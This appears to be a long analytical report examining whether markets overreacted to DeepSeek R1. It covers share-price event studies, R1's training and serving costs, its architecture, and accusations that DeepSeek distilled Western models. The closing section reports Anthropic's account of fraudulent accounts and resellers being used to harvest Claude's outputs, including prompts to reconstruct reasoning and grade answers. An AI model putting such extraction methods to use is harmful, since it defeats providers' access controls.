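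Two refinements make the 17% fall harder to justify. First, the formula assumes that investors had not considered cheap AI before that weekend. If they already saw a 10% chance of halved profits, the old price reflected it, and they would have had to raise that chance to about 42% to justify the same fall. Second, investors should have allowed for good news, since Satya Nadella and others argued that cheaper AI would increase the demand for chips. An investor who saw a 20% chance of this raising profits by half would have had to raise the chance of halved profits from zero to 54% to justify a 17% fall.

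By Bayes' rule, an investor who raises the probability that AI needs far fewer chips from 10% to 42% must think the news about DeepSeek six or seven times as likely if that is true as if it isn't. When Hassabis said in Paris that DeepSeek was "not an outlier on the efficiency curve", he was in effect saying that this ratio was close to one, because a cheap model was to be expected either way.

A one in three chance of halved profits looks high given what was known on 27 January 2025. A month earlier, DeepSeek had written that its training cost figure left out previous research and experiments. The companies that bought most of Nvidia's chips were still announcing larger budgets, and Meta had done so the previous Friday. The pessimistic case also required both that AI would need much less computing for a given result and that people would not respond by using much more AI.

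A chance of 10% or 15% would have been easy to defend, though. Anyone could test R1, and an outside team had already got DeepSeek's training method to work on a small scale. Those probabilities would justify a fall of 5% to 7.5%. By this reckoning, the market fell two or three times as far as it should have, which would be an overreaction and perhaps a massive one. But this conclusion depends entirely on the starting probability, and sensible people could have disagreed about that by a factor of two.

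The high price of Nvidia's shares relative to earnings makes it even less clear whether the reaction was excessive. At 56 times earnings, most of the company's value lay in profits many years away, so small changes in expected growth could have large effects on the price. In the simplest textbook model, a company pays out all its earnings, which grow at a steady rate forever. If that company is priced at 56 times earnings, it loses 17% of its value when investors cut their forecast of annual growth by less than 0.4 percentage points. Real companies don't grow like that, and Nvidia was growing far faster. Still, investors did not need to expect anything as drastic as halved profits, because slightly less confidence about the 2030s would have been enough to cause the fall.

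The good outcome doesn't by itself prove that the reaction was an overreaction. Suppose the probability of the bad future was exactly 34%. About two times in three, the bad future wouldn't happen, and the shares would rise from 83% of their old value to 100%, a gain of about 20%. About one time in three, they would fall to 50%, a loss of about 40%. Weighted by their probabilities, the gain and the loss cancel, so the lower price was fair. Yet in most cases a commentator looking back would see a crash followed by a full recovery, and would probably call it a panic.

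The recovery is still weak evidence that the reaction was an overreaction. Someone might think it equally likely that the right probability of a bad outcome was 34% or 5%. The good outcome had a 66% chance on the first view and a 95% chance on the second, so seeing it should raise that person's confidence in the second view from 50% to only about 59%.

### What investors were afraid of

The pattern of gains and losses across companies gives the best clue to what the probability was about. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), Bank of Italy economist Marco Taboga compared the response to R1 with the response to Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026. Both models scored close to the best American ones when they came out. R1 had very low reported costs, while Moonshot's prices for K3 were much closer to those of its leading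 competitors.

An event study measures how prices change over a short event window, the trading days around a piece of news. For R1, Taboga used a single trading day, from the close on Friday 24 January 2025 to the close on Monday 27 January, because most of the price movement happened then rather than when the model was released. For K3, prices responded almost immediately, so the window runs from the close on 15 July 2026 to the close on 17 July.

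| | R1, January 2025 | Kimi K3, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 (large American companies) | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX (chip companies) | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |
| MiniMax | not yet listed | −17.1% |
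| Zhipu AI | not yet listed | −35.1% |

The falls in the two American indices were almost identical, but different companies lost. In January 2025 the losers were the firms that supply computing power. Meta rose and Amazon was flat, although both were spending heavily on AI. Taboga concludes that investors took R1 as news about how AI is made: if a company could train and run a leading model for a small fraction of the usual cost, forecasts of chip sales were too high. That would hurt Nvidia and help its customers.

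On the evening of the crash, Hansen and Alpert (2025) attributed the losses to worries about Western dominance in AI in *AI Stock Rout*, a report for the investment research firm Morningstar. But the falling stocks they list include utilities as well as chipmakers, which fits Taboga's account better, since utilities had been a bet on data centres' demand for power. Alphabet's 4.2% fall is harder to attribute to a single cause, because the company buys chips, sells computing and makes a rival model.

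K3 is a useful comparison because it was also a strong Chinese model, but it came without a claim of startlingly cheap training. Nvidia lost about a quarter as much as it had over R1. Zhipu and MiniMax, two other Chinese AI companies, lost the most because they depend on selling models and now had a stronger competitor. Before K3, Zhipu had made the highest-scoring open-weight model on a widely used index. Shares in Alibaba and Tencent, which also make AI models but have large businesses elsewhere, hardly moved.

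This counts against one version of Hassabis's complaint, that investors simply panicked at the words "Chinese AI". If they had, they would probably have sold Nvidia much harder in July 2026. They seem to have distinguished fairly well between companies that cheap AI would hurt and companies that it would help. But they could still have marked all the losers down too far, even if they ranked them correctly.

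Taboga's figures are raw price changes, with no adjustment for anything else that happened in the same days. Both windows fell during earnings season, and the July 2026 window also overlapped with a wider fall in chip shares and a renewed escalation of the war between the United States and Iran. Taboga rejects treating the total fall as the most that a model could have caused, because good news in the window may have hidden part of the effect. The boundaries of the windows are "somewhat arbitrary", and Taboga does not claim that either release caused the price changes.

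These warnings matter less for R1 than for K3, because it is hard to name anything else on 27 January 2025 that would have cut Nvidia's share price by 17% while leaving Amazon's unchanged.

### A longer window and the companies that use AI

The measured size of the market's reaction to R1 depends a good deal on the window chosen. *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025), a preliminary paper by a doctoral student at Singapore Management University, uses a window from 21 January, the first trading day after the release, to 28 January. That window includes the rally over Stargate, the crash and the next day's rebound. Nvidia closed at about $138 on the last trading day before R1 came out and at $129 on 28 January, a fall of only about 6%.

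Zhao was mainly interested in companies that use AI. The study divided American companies by whether their executives had discussed generative AI on earnings calls in 2023 and 2024, leaving out firms that make AI models or supply the hardware. It calculated abnormal returns, meaning the part of each share's movement that its usual relationship with the wider market does not explain. The companies that had discussed AI gained 1.2% relative to those that hadn't. Across 733 companies, this came to roughly $200 billion, about a third of what Nvidia lost in a day. AI developers and their hardware suppliers had an average abnormal return of −4.6%.

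The gains were larger at companies short of money and at companies with secrets to protect, which makes sense if investors were thinking about a free model that a business could run on its own machines. As a check, Zhao repeated the analysis with companies that had talked about tariffs instead of AI, and again with the days just before the release. Neither test found an effect.

Zhao also looked for a reversal, which is the closest anyone has come to applying De Bondt and Thaler's idea to R1. The companies that use AI kept their gains over the following two weeks and month, and continued to do slightly better than the others. This suggests that investors had not overreacted, at least to the benefits of cheap AI. But De Bondt and Thaler's reversals appeared over two or three years, much longer than a month. The check also covers only the companies that gained from R1, while Hassabis was talking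 about the alarm, which showed up in the shares of the companies that lost value.

### Nvidia's shares since the crash

Nvidia itself has only one price history, and it reflects a lot of other news. The changes below are measured from its $142.62 close on the Friday before the crash.

| Date | Closing price | Change since 24 January 2025 | Other news around that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January 2025 | $118 | −17% | |
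| 28 January 2025 | $129 | −10% | |
| 3 February 2025 | $117 | −18% | US tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China |
| 20 February 2025 | $140 | −2% | Large technology companies raise AI budgets |
| 4 April 2025 | $94 | −34% | Trump's worldwide tariffs |
| 29 October 2025 | $207 | +45% | Nvidia's value passes $5 trillion |
| 20 January 2026 | $178 | +25% | Trump threatens Europe with tariffs over Greenland |
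| 6 October 2026 | about $240 | almost +70% | Record close |
| 19 November 2026 | $146 | +2% | Nvidia's chief executive has resigned |
| 4 December 2026 | about $139 | −3% | Nvidia delays its accounts |

The rebound on 28 January is the best evidence in the table for overreaction in the first sense. Nvidia's shares regained more than two fifths of their loss in one day, with little new information about chips or DeepSeek, so some sellers had apparently changed their minds. But the correction lasted less than a week. By 3 February the shares were lower than on the day of the crash, though by then tariffs on America's neighbours had given investors a separate reason to sell.

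By 20 February the shares had almost made up the loss. After the fall, Alphabet and other large buyers of chips had announced record spending plans for 2025, and investors had been worried about this spending. If the shares recovered because of this news, the recovery does not show that the earlier fall was a mistake.

Trump's tariffs in April 2025 then pushed Nvidia's shares well below their low after the DeepSeek crash. The shares jumped by almost a fifth on 9 April, when he suspended most of the tariffs, and fell again a week later after the US government restricted sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export rules. The shares did not close above their pre-crash level until June. The time they took to recover therefore reflects the trade war and the new export restriction as well as R1.

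On the day Hassabis spoke at Davos, Nvidia's stock was about 50% above its close on the day of the crash, while the S&P 500 had risen about 13%. Investors who sold in the panic had lost money by selling. The reaction was therefore an overreaction in the second sense, and Hassabis was right in that sense about the year he was looking back on.

About two thirds of that gain has since disappeared. Nvidia's shares reached a record on 6 October 2026 and had fallen nearly 40% by 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Ends at $145.98 as Shares Hit a Fresh 52-Week Low* (2026), even though its quarterly revenue had more than doubled in a year. Much of the fall followed revelations about the private conduct of its chief executive, Jensen Huang. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Shares Tumble 13% After CEO Jensen Huang Resigns* (2026) put the loss at about $800 billion in one week, more than on the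 day of the DeepSeek crash. The board reinstated Huang on 23 November, after his resignation.

On 4 December Nvidia's shares fell another 7.8% as the company delayed its quarterly accounts, citing weaknesses in its financial controls, according to MarketWatch's *Nvidia's stock falls further as 10-Q filing is delayed* (2026). ABC News' *Nvidia misses an SEC deadline for a quarterly report* (2026) adds that the company was investigating Huang's relationships and whether its chips had reached China illegally. Investors were also nervous that day about OpenAI's revenue targets, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026). 每日经济新闻's *英伟达股价跌幅超过9%* (2026), a Chinese market bulletin, valued Nvidia at $3.30 trillion during the session, compared with about $3.5 trillion just before the DeepSeek crash.

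An investor who held Nvidia from 24 January 2025 to 4 December 2026 ended slightly down, before dividends. Judged by the share price alone, selling in January 2025 looked foolish when Hassabis spoke, but now looks fairly shrewd for anyone who sold at the 24 January price. Neither impression has much to do with DeepSeek. Huang's private life and Nvidia's accounting controls have no bearing on whether R1 reduced the need for chips, and investors in January 2025 could not have priced them in.

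## What it cost to train and use R1

The $5.6 million that alarmed investors was the cost of one training run for V3, R1's base model. Hassabis was right that people exaggerated how cheap R1 was, but the people who quoted DeepSeek's figure exaggerated more than DeepSeek did.

### How DeepSeek arrived at the figure

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) calculates the cost of training V3 by multiplying the hours DeepSeek's H800 chips ran by a rental price. Nearly all the hours went into pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens at 180,000 chip-hours per trillion, for a total of 2.664 million chip-hours, or about 54 days on its cluster of 2,048 chips. It spent another 119,000 chip-hours training V3 to handle longer documents and 5,000 on post-training, which turns the model into an assistant that answers questions.

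R1 needed further training. DeepSeek did not disclose what that cost until September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). According to its supplement, 512 H800s ran for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner, and for about 80 hours to train R1. DeepSeek used another 5,000 chip-hours to create examples for R1 to learn from.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
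|---|---|---|
| V3, pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3, longer documents | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3, post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| V3, total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Examples for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| R1 stage, total | 147,000 | $294,000 |
| V3 and R1 together | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

The computing for R1, including V3, therefore comes to about $5.9 million. The figure of $294,000 for R1 leaves out 95% of that, because R1 started from V3's parameters. The price of $2 an hour is an assumption, not what DeepSeek paid, but even at $4 an hour the total would be under $12 million.

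### What the figure leaves out

DeepSeek wrote that its total for V3 excluded "the costs associated with prior research and ablation experiments". In an ablation experiment, researchers train a model with one component removed or changed to see whether that component helps. A laboratory may run hundreds of these before settling on a design. DeepSeek also tested R1's training on a smaller, 30-billion-parameter model and did not include that work in the $294,000.

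The $5.576 million thus covers only the final training run. Developing V3 also meant paying for experiments, failed runs, data and salaries. DeepSeek had about 150 employees, according to *DeepSeek Debates*, a 2025 article by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. If those employees earned an average of only $100,000, a year's wages would come to $15 million, nearly three times the cost of the final run.

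The hardware DeepSeek owned cost far more still. Patel and colleagues estimated that the company had access to around 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and the H800. They estimated that the servers cost about $1.6 billion and that operating them cost $944 million. They compared citing the $6 million figure to treating one item on a product's bill of materials as the cost of the whole product.

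These are outside estimates, based on SemiAnalysis's model of the accelerator market and on the buying history of DeepSeek's backer High-Flyer, which bought 10,000 older Nvidia chips in 2021. About 10,000 of the 50,000 were H800s and another 10,000 were H100s, and DeepSeek had many H20s on order. Patel and colleagues were confident only in a lower figure for DeepSeek's total hardware spending to date, well over $500 million. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also cited the 50,000 chips, but he took the count from SemiAnalysis and did not independently confirm it. He guessed that the chips had cost about $1 billion.

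Even if the count is right, R1 did not cost $1.6 billion, because High-Flyer and DeepSeek shared the chips and also used them for trading, other research and answering users' questions. Running all year, 50,000 chips would supply 438 million chip-hours, and training V3 and R1 took less than 1% of that. Nobody outside the company knows how much of the rest went into experiments for the two models, so R1's full development cost is unknown, though it was surely many times $6 million.

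### Who exaggerated

In the days after the crash, several people criticised DeepSeek for omitting costs it had already said its figure excluded. Analysts at Bank of America called the $5.58 million claim "misleading" because it did not cover research, experiments, algorithms and data, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. This matches DeepSeek's own list of exclusions almost word for word. Hassabis was correct when he said in Paris that DeepSeek seemed to have reported only the final training round, but DeepSeek had disclosed this six weeks earlier.

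The exaggeration came mainly from newspapers comparing the cost of DeepSeek's final run with what American companies spent on building models, or even on whole data centres. In *Written Testimony* to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Allen said that comparing $5 million with the hundreds of millions that American firms require was not "apples-to-apples". Allen overcorrected slightly by adding that DeepSeek had left out the computing for post-training. DeepSeek had included V3's post-training, which came to only $10,000.

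DeepSeek was partly to blame. It stressed its "economical training costs" more than once. In the V3 report's abstract, which is the part most people read, it gave the number of chip-hours for the model's "full training" without the warning that this excluded earlier research. It also wrote that V3's post-training drew on answers from an early model in the R1 series. The 5,000 chip-hours listed for post-training can hardly include the training of that model, since R1-Zero alone took 101,000.

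Hassabis also told Google DeepMind's staff in February 2025 that DeepSeek had probably used more hardware than it said, PYMNTS reported, and at Davos he again said that it had understated how much computing power it used. If he meant the final training run, he was accusing DeepSeek of publishing false numbers. SemiAnalysis's estimate doesn't support that accusation, because a company can own 50,000 chips and train a model on 2,048 of them.

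*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (Press, 2025) provides some evidence that the reported hours are about right. Press tested them against scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's size and the amount of training text to the computing required. From V3's published design, he calculated 2.9 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, or about 2.5 million chip-hours, compared with the 2.8 million DeepSeek had reported. His dollar estimate was also lower, at $2.9 million, because he assumed that a chip costs $10,000 a year, or about $1.14 an hour. Press concluded that DeepSeek's training was consistent with the scaling laws, but at an especially favourable point within them.

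The match is partly luck, because Press assumed that V3 did most of its training on passages of about 32,000 tokens, whereas DeepSeek moved to passages of that length only after pre-training. Comparing each token with those before it takes more work in long passages, and his formula would give roughly 1.5 million hours for much shorter ones. His method is therefore accurate to within about a factor of two, which is still enough to rule out the idea that V3 must have needed ten or twenty times the reported computing.

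A more basic weakness is that Press had to rely on DeepSeek for the amount of training text. As Amodei pointed out in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, anyone who downloads V3 can count its parameters but not the tokens it was trained on. If DeepSeek had trained on 30 trillion tokens and reported 14.8 trillion, its costs would have been about twice what it said, and Press's check would not have caught the difference. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training V3 emitted 597 tons of carbon dioxide, against 5,184 for GPT-4 and 8,930 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The low figure for V3 is also consistent with a small training run, but such estimates start from the hardware and training time, which DeepSeek itself reported.

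The *Nature* paper also weakens a suspicion that SemiAnalysis raised in January 2025. Patel and colleagues noted that DeepSeek had not said how much computing R1's extra training took, and inferred that the figure would have shown that the company had more chips than it had disclosed. They thought that generating the training examples, in particular, must have taken significant computing. DeepSeek later put this at 5,000 GPU hours, or $10,000. Amodei was closer when he wrote that R1 was probably very cheap to produce once V3 existed, because reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that every company was still spending little on it.

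### Final runs compared with final runs

A fair comparison sets V3's final training run against other companies' final runs. The usual source for these costs is the AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University's institute for AI (Stanford HAI), which estimates them with the research group Epoch AI. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* lists V3 at about $6 million, but notes in a footnote that some reports dispute this figure once salaries, capital expenditure and research are included. The table below compares V3 with three American models, for which Taboga quotes the Index's estimates.

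The last column shows what each model's training run would have cost in late December 2024, when V3 came out, if the cost of reaching a given ability falls fourfold every year. That rate is Amodei's guess, and the projections are rough.

| Model | Released | Estimated computing cost | Multiple of V3's cost | Cost in December 2024 on a fourfold yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | $79 million | 14 | about $7 million |
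| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google) | December 2023 | $192 million | 34 | about $45 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | $170 million | 30 | about $95 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | $5.6 million | 1 | $5.6 million |

So V3 was cheap even in a fair comparison. Its final run cost between a fourteenth and a thirty-fourth as much as the final runs of the American models. That gap is large, though much smaller than the one between $6 million and the billions people were quoting in January.

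The estimates are uncertain because OpenAI and Google don't publish their training costs. Sam Altman has indicated that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, at least a quarter more than the Index's figure, though he may have been counting more than the final run. Epoch AI separately calculates the full development cost of some models, including staff and experiments. It found that hardware made up 47–67% of that cost for models such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra.

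### Whether V3 was an outlier

Hassabis gave no figures when he said that DeepSeek was "not an outlier on the efficiency curve". Amodei had already made the argument in more detail in the essay he published on 29 January 2025, two days after the crash. Amodei also runs a competitor of DeepSeek, and he wrote the essay to defend export controls, but he explained his reasoning and accepted the $6 million figure at face value.

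Amodei uses the term "compute multiplier" for each new way of getting the same ability from less computing. A multiplier of two lets a company train a $10 million model for $5 million. Most are small, around 1.2, and very large ones of about ten appear only occasionally. In 2020, his team estimated that better algorithms alone cut the computing needed by a factor of 1.68 a year. He guessed that by 2025 the yearly factor was about four, including gains from better hardware and engineering.

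He then applied this to V3:

1. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train, nine to twelve months before he was writing.
2. At the usual rate, a model as good as Sonnet should have become three or four times cheaper to train since then.
3. V3 was not as good as Sonnet. Amodei allowed another factor of two for this, which he thought generous to DeepSeek.
4. V3 should therefore have cost about an eighth as much as Sonnet if DeepSeek was merely keeping up with the trend.

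V3's cost fits the trend if Sonnet cost about $45 million, eight times as much as V3. If Sonnet cost less, V3 was slightly more expensive than the trend predicts. Amodei, who knows Sonnet's actual cost but did not give it, wrote that DeepSeek was "on-trend at best and probably not even that".

The conclusion depends heavily on the fourfold rate, which is a guess. At the older rate of 1.68, V3 would be cheaper than the trend predicts if Sonnet cost more than about $19 million, and Amodei's figure of "a few" tens of millions suggests it did. The factor of two for quality is also a guess, and Amodei had an obvious interest in rating his own company's model highly.

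Whether V3's cost fits Amodei's trend depends on which of the AI Index estimates is the starting point. Starting from GPT-4, the projected cost for December 2024 is about $7 million, slightly more than V3 cost. Starting from Gemini 1.0 Ultra or Llama 3.1, it is at least eight times V3's cost. GPT-4o, which Stanford HAI counted among the leading models, took an estimated 38 billion petaFLOP to train (a petaFLOP is a quadrillion arithmetic operations). V3 took about 3.3 billion, less than a tenth as much, by the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token. OpenAI released GPT-4o only seven months before V3, and even a full year of Amodei's trend would explain only a fourfold difference.

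Hassabis's claim therefore holds up fairly well if the curve means what the most efficient American laboratories could do, but badly if it means what Meta was doing or what Google had done a year earlier. Amodei called V3 "the real innovation" and praised its engineering. Patel and colleagues also thought the fall in cost was normal, and expected another fivefold fall by the end of 2025, but they added that DeepSeek was the first to reach this combination of cost and ability. Being first put DeepSeek at least slightly ahead of the curve.

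### Whether the trend was news

Even if V3 was exactly on trend, investors who hadn't known about the trend could still have learned something from it. Amodei told ChinaTalk that much of the reaction came from people who had not been following the technology closely and "had missed many of the previous steps". For such people, a cheap model from an unknown company is evidence that AI is getting cheaper, even if Google's engineers expected it.

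The information was public. Companies publish their prices, and Stanford HAI calculated that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the original ChatGPT, fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. Professional investors who owned billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia shares might reasonably have known this. If they didn't, part of the fall in Nvidia's share price on 27 January was a late response to public information, and it would be odd to call that part an overreaction.

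However, Amodei's main point was that companies respond to each improvement by training better models, and spend more in total. According to Epoch AI, the cost of the final run for leading models has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, even as the cost of any given ability fell. It has kept growing since R1. *The price of the frontier*, Poleg's chart based on Epoch AI's database up to July 2026, shows that the cost of the most expensive training run has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4. Investors had a reason to sell Nvidia if they knew only that AI was getting cheaper, but not if they also knew that total spending was rising. This is largely why Amodei found the 17% fall "baffling".

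Even experts learned something from V3, because a Chinese company was the first to demonstrate the expected saving. Amodei wrote that this had never happened before and was "geopolitically significant". This was a good reason to reconsider China's position in AI, but it was little evidence of how many chips the world will buy.

### What users paid

The low price of using R1 was another reason for the excitement. DeepSeek charged developers $0.55 per million input tokens, the text they send to the model, and $2.19 per million output tokens, the text it writes. OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1, about 27 times as much. For a question of 1,000 tokens and an answer of 10,000, including the reasoning, a developer would pay about 2 cents for R1 and 62 cents for o1.

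R1 was even cheaper than models that don't reason before they answer. Taboga lists GPT-4o at $2.50 and $10, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at $3 and $15. S&P Global noted that cost had become the leading factor in how organisations prioritise AI projects, and that R1's price could lead them to use reasoning models for a wider range of tasks. Five months later, Zhou, Kourabi and Patel (2025) recalled in *DeepSeek Debrief* that the low price had made people fear AI models would become a commodity, distinguished only by price.

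R1 and o1 were close in performance but not equal. In DeepSeek's own comparison, R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME mathematics competition and o1 scored 79.2%. o1 led by 75.7% to 71.5% on graduate-level science questions and by 47.0% to 30.1% on a test of factual knowledge. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble getting access to the model from China.

The price gap is also an imperfect measure of the difference in cost. OpenAI could charge $60 while it had the only model of this kind, so part of the gap was probably profit. That price was 27 times R1's output price, but by the end of January OpenAI was selling o3-mini for only twice R1's price. Patel and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek was selling R1 at cost to win users. Taboga adds that DeepSeek could not have kept the price high for long, because R1's open weights let other companies undercut it.

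A month before R1, Google had released Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a reasoning model from Hassabis's own laboratory. According to Patel and colleagues, it cost considerably less to use than R1 and beat it on the only three tests for which Google had published results. This is limited evidence, but it gives some outside support to Hassabis's claim in Paris that Gemini offered better performance for its cost. It also suggests that well-informed people had no reason to be shocked by R1's price, although few of them seem to have noticed Google's.

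### Why R1 was cheap to run

R1 was cheap to run, whatever DeepSeek's profit margin, mostly because of V3's design. Part of that design is a mixture of experts, which saves money only if the work is spread evenly among the experts. The experts are on different chips, so if too many tokens go to one of them, the other chips sit idle until it finishes.

Earlier designs dealt with uneven load by penalising the model for it during training, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert a small adjustable bonus. The model scores how well each expert suits a token, adds the bonus, and sends the token to the experts with the highest totals. After every training step, the system slightly lowers the bonus of overloaded experts and slightly raises that of underused ones. The bonus affects which experts the model chooses, but not how much weight it gives their output.

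A bigger saving on long answers comes from what DeepSeek calls multi-head latent attention. To write each token, a language model uses information from all the earlier tokens in the conversation. To avoid reprocessing them each time, it stores two lists of numbers, called a key and a value, for each token in every layer. The model uses the key to calculate how relevant the token is, and the value holds the information it takes from that token. This key-value cache grows with every token and takes up the chip's memory, which limits how many users one machine can serve at once. The problem is worst for reasoning models because they write so many tokens.

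V3 stores a short summary in place of the full key and value. If *h* is the model's internal description of a token, it calculates

*c* = *W*₁*h*

where *W*₁ is a table of learned numbers that compresses *h* into a much shorter list, *c*. When the model needs the key and the value, it recovers them from the summary as *W*₂*c* and *W*₃*c*, using two more learned tables. The cache has to hold only *c* and a small extra piece that records the token's position. Patel and colleagues put the reduction at about 93.3%, which means that the same amount of memory can hold about fifteen times as much conversation. They considered this a key reason for DeepSeek's low prices, and wrote that it had caught the attention of many leading American laboratories. DeepSeek had already introduced it in May 2024 with V3's predecessor, eight months before the crash.

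DeepSeek also trained V3 to predict more than one token ahead. This improves what the model learns and can make it faster to use, because the model can draft the next few tokens and check them together instead of producing them one by one. DeepSeek stored and processed many of the numbers in an eight-bit format, which takes half the memory of the more usual sixteen-bit format. Patel and colleagues noted that leading American laboratories had been training in eight bits for some time.

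A model with a low price per token can still be expensive to use if it needs more tokens to answer. Stanford HAI reports a comparison of models from 2025 in which two later versions of V3 used the most electricity, about 23 watt-hours for a medium-length question, compared with five or six for Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus.

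## Whether R1 relied on Western models and whether it was new

Hassabis also claimed that R1 "wasn't sort of de novo", because DeepSeek had trained it on Western models' outputs, and that Chinese labs had yet to go beyond the frontier. There is little public evidence that DeepSeek used a Western model's answers to teach R1 to reason, and fairly good evidence that it didn't need to. His claim about innovation is better supported, though mainly because he set such a high standard for what counts as innovation.

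### What "not de novo" could mean

A developer may deliberately collect answers from a rival's model and train on them, which is what Hassabis alleged. Its model may also be trained on chatbots' answers by accident, because people have posted so many of them on the web. Its engineers may also use ideas that other laboratories published.

All AI developers use published ideas. R1 is a transformer, and its training algorithm is a simplified version of one that OpenAI researchers published in 2017. DeepSeek also tried a search technique inspired by AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Hassabis's lab, but reported in *DeepSeek-R1* that it could not get it to work at scale. If "not de novo" only means that DeepSeek built on other people's research, the same is true of Google's Gemini.

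DeepSeek wrote that V3's pre-training text came entirely from ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", from which V3 may have learned indirectly. V3's knowledge cutoff is July 2024, two months before OpenAI released the first version of o1, so V3 could have learned from ChatGPT's ordinary answers on the web but not from o1's. Nobody outside DeepSeek can measure how much those pages helped without seeing the training data.

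### OpenAI's allegation and DeepSeek's answer

The accusation of deliberate copying came two days after the crash. OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen evidence of distillation, according to Semafor's *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of training competitor on its model* (2025). In a more cautious public statement, OpenAI said it was "aware of and reviewing" the signs. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, told Fox News that there was "substantial evidence". But OpenAI declined to give details to Nolan, whose *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’* (2025) points out that it would be hard to prove what DeepSeek had done without DeepSeek's internal data. Even if OpenAI notices that an account has asked its models a suspicious number of questions, it can't see what the owner does with the answers.

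DeepSeek replied eight months later, when *Nature*'s referees raised the matter. Its researchers said R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, called this denial "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who refereed the paper, could not be completely sure that DeepSeek was telling the truth. But he thought other laboratories' results with the method showed that it probably worked well enough without OpenAI's examples.

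The denial is narrower than it may sound. DeepSeek attributes R1's reasoning examples to its own models, but about 200,000 of the examples it used to fine-tune R1 covered other tasks, such as writing and translation. It took some of these from V3's fine-tuning data and wrote less about where they originally came from. If DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 on OpenAI's answers, it seems most likely to have done so through these examples.

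There were also few models R1 could have learned to reason from. GPT-4o solved 9.3% of the problems from the 2024 AIME mathematics competition and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 16.0%, while R1 solved 79.8%. Only o1 was strong enough to learn from, and OpenAI hid its raw reasoning. Nolan thought the step-by-step answers o1 did show might have been enough to help. That is possible, but DeepSeek also trained a version of R1 without any worked examples, and it did almost as well on the same competition.

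Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, also supported DeepSeek on this point. On 28 January 2025 he congratulated the company and wrote that its paper showed it had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. OpenAI made its accusation the next day. Chen's statement and the accusation are compatible, since a company can discover a method independently and still use answers from a rival's model as data, but his statement makes it hard to describe R1 as simply a copy.

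At Davos, four months after the *Nature* paper came out, Hassabis repeated his claim about Western models. In the written accounts of the interview, he neither answers DeepSeek's denial nor offers new evidence.

### The accusations of February 2026

More detailed accusations followed within five weeks of Davos, but they concern later models. On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to the House of Representatives' select committee on China. According to Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI accused DeepSeek of using "new, obfuscated methods" to collect outputs from American models and train R1's successor. Just Security quotes a passage in which OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek's employees wrote code to collect those outputs automatically and disguised their access by going through other companies' services.

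Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million, and DeepSeek for about 150,000, or less than 1%.

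Anthropic reported that it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers. In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which would produce training examples for a reasoning model. In others, Claude graded answers against a list of criteria, so that DeepSeek could use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also had Claude write inoffensive versions of politically sensitive questions, probably to teach its own models to avoid subjects that the Chinese government censors.

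By comparison, DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on about 800,000 examples averaging over 5,000 tokens each. Even if every exchange with Claude had become a training example, that would have been less than a fifth as many. But a small number of exchanges can still be valuable if they teach something DeepSeek's models did badly, and Anthropic could count only the exchanges from accounts it caught.

Anthropic gave no dates for DeepSeek's campaign and did not mention R1, which was released thirteen months before the accusation. The accusation is therefore weak evidence about R1. It does support a general suspicion that DeepSeek was willing to copy, and copying may well explain part of what DeepSeek's later models can do.

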